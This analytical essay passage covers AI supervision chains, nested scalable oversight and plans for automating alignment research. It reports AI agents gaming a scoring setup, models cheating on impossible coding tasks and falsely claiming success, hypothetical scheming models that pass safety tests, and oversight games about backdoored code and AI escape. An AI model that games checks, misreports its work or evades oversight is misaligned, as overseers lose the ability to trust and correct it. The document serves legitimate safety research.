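Choosing intermediate models has the same problem. In the earlier calculation, the best single intermediate model had a ceiling halfway between those of the models at the two ends, but nobody can measure a ceiling on questions without known answers. The filter in the chess chain also needed graded examples of each teacher's work.

People could tune a chain on questions they can answer and then use the same settings on harder ones. This works only if good settings carry over, but the chess filter was almost useless on multiple-choice questions.

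Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest testing supervision methods in advance on two kinds of task, work that only experts can judge and completed research too recent to be in a model's training data. A chain could start with labels from non-experts, while experts withheld the correct answers until a single test at the end. This would show whether a chain can take a student past its human supervisor, though only up to the experts' level.

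### Human errors and human knowledge

Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. Both could matter more in a chain than in a single transfer.

The first is that future models will probably be good at predicting what people would say. Suppose a human rater tends to accept confident-sounding wrong answers. A model that has read much human writing may already have learned about this weakness, so it can easily learn to give answers the rater would accept. GPT-4 may not have learned anything comparable about the mistakes of a GPT-2-level model, which would make those mistakes harder to copy. In preliminary experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when their teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

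This problem can spread beyond the first link of a chain, even though only $M_2$ learns directly from a person. $M_2$ can pass the person's mistakes on in its labels, and $M_3$, which is larger and has read similar human writing, may recognize the pattern even more easily. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors, which is one reason to expect corrections higher up a chain, but that trend could reverse with human errors.

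The second difference is that the pretraining of today's student models included human-level answers. The chess models, for example, were trained on games by strong players, so they may have needed only a hint about which moves to produce. No text shows how to do a task that nobody has mastered. A model might still work out how to do it, but Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit.

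Every step in a chain depends on this knowledge. Above human level, each model could become worse at correcting errors in its labels just as people lose the ability to check those corrections. In the earlier example with four models, lowering the PGR of only the last step from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the final score from 61.9 to 51.4.

Researchers could test this in chess, because engines can grade moves that are better than any human player's. They could pretrain a family of models on data that excludes games by strong players, then check whether a chain still beats direct transfer.

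### Nested scalable oversight

Engels and colleagues study a different kind of chain, nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one. If oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, and they give the players Elo ratings, as in chess. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

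$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, while an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

Every model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Both depend on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They assume that each of these two ratings is flat for models too weak to play, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and becomes flat again once extra ability no longer helps.

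All the steps have to succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities for each step. If both game ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability, and $n$ steps divide the gap equally, this product is

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta_d - \Delta_g + \Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

where $\Delta_g$ is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final opponent, and $\Delta_d$ is the gap between their ratings in the game. In one of the paper's examples, $\Delta_g$ is 500 and $\Delta_d$ is 300. The game therefore favours the overseer, who would have a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. The formula gives these results:

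| Steps | Overseer's rating compared with opponent's | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 lower | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 lower | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 33 higher | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 75 higher | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Adding a step makes each game easier for the overseer but gives it one more game it could lose. Two steps work best here, but oversight still fails more than 80% of the time.

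Extra steps help only because the game favours the overseer. Without the 200-point advantage, the chance of success would be 5.3% with one step and 3.7% with two. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the overseer has no advantage. If the game is extremely easy for the overseer, the best number of steps approaches $\Delta_g \ln(10)/400$, which is about three for a gap $\Delta_g$ of 500.

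They also measured ratings in four games and used the ratings to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimates already assume the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify the one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
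| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains deliberately hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI in a simulated company from escaping | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so debate's much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. Success generally falls further as the final opponent gets stronger. In every game except Backdoor Code, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, and larger gaps called for more steps. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

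The exact percentages deserve little confidence. The 14 models in the study span only 274 points of general ability, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that steps fail independently, but failures in real oversight could depend on one another. The opponents were also ordinary models told to play a role, not models that had become adversarial through training.

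Repeating the process adds to the risk. If a complete round of nested oversight failed 10% of the time, and failures were independent, the chance of seven rounds without a failure would be 48%.

These numbers do not predict how well a supervision chain would work. In nested oversight, the overseer tries to detect bad behaviour, and neither model learns. A supervision chain instead trains the student, without checking whether it is trustworthy. Engels and colleagues suggest that their framework could also cover finetuning on weak labels, but leave this for future work.

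A chain for superhuman systems would probably need both parts. $M_2$ could label the training data for $M_3$, and developers could then use a separate test to decide whether $M_3$ should label data for $M_4$. A wrong label usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but if a model with goals of its own wrongly passes the test, it could choose its labels to serve those goals.

### Passing on labels or handing over research

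In a supervision chain, models pass on labels while people design the training. Many plans for advanced AI would eventually have models do the design work too. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a sequence in which copies of Agent N work with people on aligning Agent N+1 and estimating the probability that it is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research each time.

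The most relevant current example is an Anthropic experiment that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Instances of Claude looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97. They worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

An intermediate model could have fit between these two sizes, but none of the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe uses one. Their eleven categories for the agents' ideas don't include chains either. The best of the five methods reached a PGR of 0.93, so the method that reached 0.97 may not be among them.

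Two of the five add an extra round of labelling, using the large model itself. In one, called "epiplexity", the large model trains on half of the weakly labelled examples and relabels the other half, then the halves swap roles. A new copy of the model trains on the new labels, with less weight on those that seem hard to learn. This method reached 0.62.

When Zhou and colleagues had a student relabel its own training questions, the next model performed worse. Wen and colleagues may have got a better result partly because their model relabelled only examples it had not trained on. But their method has several other components, and they do not report how much the relabelling contributed.

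According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The company's summary calls the method that failed to help Claude Sonnet 4 the most effective one, but according to the full account, that method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment.

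The agents depended heavily on ground truth. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation, and repeated this. The process resembled a supervision chain, except that each teacher was chosen using the correct answers. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a clear measure of success, and says most alignment problems lack one.

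*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a more recent Anthropic study, comes closer to a weaker model training its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by one index. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit covering ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and power seeking. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

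This result is encouraging for delegation across a small gap. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the 65% may be inflated because it comes from the same audit the team used to choose the winning solution. The audit also covers only known types of failure.

The study's main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve small open models and did not allow training data from larger models. Most of the resulting methods used the small model's own outputs, so they were closer to self-training than to a supervision chain.

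### Is bootstrapping a reasonable plan?

*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* defines alignment bootstrapping as building an AI that can do AI research but is not yet powerful enough to threaten human survival, then using it to speed up alignment research, hopefully by enough to solve the remaining problems. The post identifies this idea in plans from Google DeepMind and Anthropic and in several researchers' proposals.

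MichaelDickens (2025) argues in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* that the plan is bad regardless of its details. Companies would rely on AI to solve a problem of unknown difficulty that they do not expect to solve themselves. The method is untried, and failure could be catastrophic. This is a strong reason for caution, but it does not establish how likely the plan is to fail or whether any available alternative is safer.

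Another objection is that companies may not use their models this way. Most of their researchers now work on making AI more capable, and competition could push them to assign human-level AI to the same work. One reply is that alignment may not need a larger share of the effort. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, alignment could keep pace with a constant share. It could even advance faster than capabilities if a shortage of computing power slows capabilities research more than alignment research.

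Bowkis and colleagues make the most detailed case against delegation, and their argument does not assume that models sabotage anything. Much alignment research involves judgments that people often get wrong, such as whether success on a test means a model will behave well after deployment. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Errors are already common on difficult tasks. The paper cites company tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

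Sound individual studies can also add up to a misleading conclusion. Suppose people initially think Agent N+1 is equally likely to be scheming or not, and Agent N produces ten studies. Each result is twice as likely if the new agent is not scheming as it is if the agent is scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%. Agents that share weights and training data may be especially likely to make the same assumption.

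In most fields, later work can correct such mistakes. But if a mistaken safety assessment leads developers to deploy a dangerous system, they may not be able to correct the mistake afterward.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* presents a more hopeful view, in which people would need to align only the first AI that can replace human alignment researchers. That system would build a slightly more capable and trustworthy successor, which would build the next, so people would never have to supervise a vastly superhuman system themselves.

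The argument leaves humans less to do, but it depends heavily on the first system. In an online exchange about when to hand over responsibility to AI, critics asked why anyone should trust a model's alignment research if people can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones. The reply was that people could train the model to improve its views as a reasonable person would, and check how it responds to new evidence. If the model wasn't secretly misaligned, seemed safe and competent, and would stay that way without people involved, its conclusions should be about as good as the ones people would reach with much more time.

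This is plausible if people can establish those conditions. But a model can seem competent because people miss its mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues describe. Checking its reasoning on old problems with known outcomes would help, though newer problems could require a different kind of judgment.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith suggests using AI first for experiments that people can check, including tests of ways to evaluate work that is harder to check. Anthropic similarly hopes its automated researchers could find a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects. Developers could then use that method to train models to evaluate research that has no clear score. A supervision chain might be one such method.

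This doesn't fully remove the circularity. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, which discusses an earlier OpenAI plan, calls it a chicken-and-egg problem, because developers need alignment before they can safely build the AI that is supposed to solve it. It proposes starting with an initial alignment solution and improving on it. People would still have to know that this initial solution was good enough.

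"Bumpers", a proposal on Anthropic's alignment blog, says that a definitive solution is unlikely to arrive in time and that developers are even less likely to know if they have found one. It still predicts that they can "muddle through". Part of the argument for going ahead is that weak regulation and competition between companies may leave no time to wait for a full solution. This defends bootstrapping as the best available option, and the defence would be weaker if companies could agree to slow down.

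Recent evidence suggests that checking even the first system in a chain may be difficult. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for the behaviours involved, but it found the problem only after it had caused incidents. With a more capable model, developers might not have time to make such a correction.

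Slow experiments could also become a problem. Chen and colleagues were able to test hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. They warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure. Anthropic said in its post about the incidents that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance, and that it supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development.
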